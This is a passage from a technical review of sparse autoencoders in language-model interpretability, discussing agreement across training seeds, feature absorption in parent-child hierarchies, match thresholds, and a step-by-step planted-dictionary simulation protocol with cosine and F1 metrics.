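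The same changes made agreement worse on real activations, although the reconstruction error on Pythia fell from 0.166 to 0.148. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation. Other evidence on whether a stronger encoder helps is also mixed. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) solve a sparse coding problem for each sample instead of using a linear encoder. They report near-perfect recovery in 16 synthetic settings, and dictionaries that are 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six SAE baselines on vision and language data. But in *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that autoencoders with matching pursuit used the overlap between features to improve reconstruction without learning the features.

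Nelson and colleagues also prove two theorems about when autoencoders agree. The first shows that some dictionaries allow different encoders to produce different codes with equal accuracy, so two autoencoders can agree on the atoms but not on the codes. The second shows that two autoencoders must nearly agree on both if their reconstruction errors are small, the union of any two observed sets of active atoms is close to orthogonal, and the active sets vary enough to separate every pair of atoms.

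A dictionary other than the true one can satisfy these conditions. A child feature such as "dog" that never occurs without its parent "animal" violates the last condition, because no samples separate the two. If the two always appear in the same proportion, a dictionary that merges them into one atom can satisfy all the conditions. Two runs would then agree on the merged atom, but their agreement would not be evidence about whether the network represents "dog" separately from "animal".

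Disagreement between runs is also ambiguous, because two runs can find different true features if the model has more features than the autoencoder has latents. For example, if each run picked 131,000 features at random from about 440,000, the two runs would share about 30% of their features. Nelson and colleagues are right that unstable training cannot reliably recover one complete true dictionary, but a feature that appears in only one run may still be real.

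Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which features recur. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms in the text, but together they spanned subspaces that did recur. A synthetic model reproduced this pattern when the true features had low rank. Dense Gaussian coefficients create the same ambiguity about individual features under l1.

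The threshold for a match affects all such figures. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts two features as paired if their cosine exceeds 0.7. A fully merged child atom has a cosine of 0.707 with the true one, so it would pass this threshold. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass an output test, which compares the effects of editing the two features. That count is more informative for anyone who plans to edit the model, but two copies of the same merged atom would pass the output test too.

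### Do sparse autoencoders find real features?

The best evidence that sparse autoencoders can recover true features comes from data where those features are known, such as the toy experiments with independent features and Tang and colleagues' benchmark. In language models, the latents that recur across random seeds matter most for prediction. Random or meaningless directions would not explain this.

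Absorption and the drift at low L0 both lower the training loss, which is equally direct evidence that the objective favours other dictionaries.

Both findings can hold within one autoencoder. A feature that often occurs without its relatives has a good chance of getting its own atom, while a feature in a hierarchy is likely to get a mixed one. Nobody knows how many of a language model's features fall into each group. If a latent fires on examples of a concept, that is therefore reasonable evidence that its direction is related to the concept, but not that its atom contains nothing else.

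### Testing an objective with a planted dictionary

Simulation can show whether a particular training setup would preserve the true dictionary if the data had realistic sparsity, coherence and co-occurrence. Wu and Yu used this method for a basis, and *Sparse but Wrong* used it for BatchTopK. The steps for a new autoencoder are as follows.

1. **Estimate the data's properties.** From an autoencoder already trained on the model, record how often each latent fires, the sizes of its coefficients and the cosines between decoder vectors. For pairs of latents, record the share of one latent's samples in which the other also fires.
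2. **Generate data with known features.** Use the estimates to draw atoms and positive codes, and add noise. The SynthSAEBench toolkit can produce correlated, hierarchical and overlapping features, and its standard model has 16,384 of them.
3. **Plant the dictionary.** Set the decoder to the true atoms, freeze it, and train the encoder and biases until the loss levels off. Otherwise a poor initial encoder could move the atoms, even if the objective would have kept them in place.
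4. **Measure the slope.** Average the decoder's gradient over many batches, and remove the part that only changes an atom's length. A clear remaining slope shows which way each atom will move.
5. **Release the decoder and train.** Use the intended penalty or L0, optimiser and number of samples, but switch off any resetting of dead latents.
6. **Measure the drift.** Record the angle between each atom and its starting direction, and compare the final loss with the loss at the planted dictionary.

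The estimates in the first step come from an autoencoder that may already have merged features. If a child's latent has absorbed the parent, the parent's latent stays off when the child is present, and the measured co-occurrence is too low. The simulation should therefore include co-occurrence levels above the estimate. It should also include several values of L0 and different numbers of spare latents.

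A control run with independent, orthogonal features shows how much the atoms move from optimiser noise alone. For an l1 autoencoder, repeating the test with smaller penalties also helps, since the Lasso shifts even a stable dictionary by an amount proportional to $\lambda$. If a child occurs with its parent in 75% of the child's samples, the earlier estimate for non-negative codes gives a tilt of about $3\lambda$, which is 17 degrees at $\lambda=0.1$ and 1.7 degrees at $\lambda=0.01$. If the child never occurs alone, the tilt approaches 45 degrees however small the penalty is. Training must last long enough to show this, because the pull on the atoms also weakens as $\lambda$ decreases. The slope from the fourth step helps distinguish a stable dictionary from one drifting slowly.

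If the final loss is lower than at the start, the new dictionary is better than the planted one under the objective. If the loss is higher, the optimiser is the problem, perhaps because its step size is too large. A second run from a random start tests whether training can find the planted dictionary. If the run from the planted dictionary stays there and the random run ends elsewhere with a higher loss, more restarts or a better optimiser may help.

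The mean cosine between matched atoms and true features can hide serious errors. If 10% of the atoms tilt by 45 degrees and the rest do not move, the mean is still 0.97. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two scores from SynthSAEBench that are useful together. One is this mean cosine, and the other is an F1 score for how well each latent's firing predicts the presence of its best-matching feature.

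In the parent-and-child data with 80 parent-only and 20 joint samples, the merged dictionary gives the parent's latent a perfect cosine. That latent misses the 20 joint samples, so its F1 score is 0.89. The child's latent has a perfect F1 score but a cosine of only 0.71. Each score shows only one of the two errors, so the drift report should give both scores for every feature and list parents and children separately from independent features.
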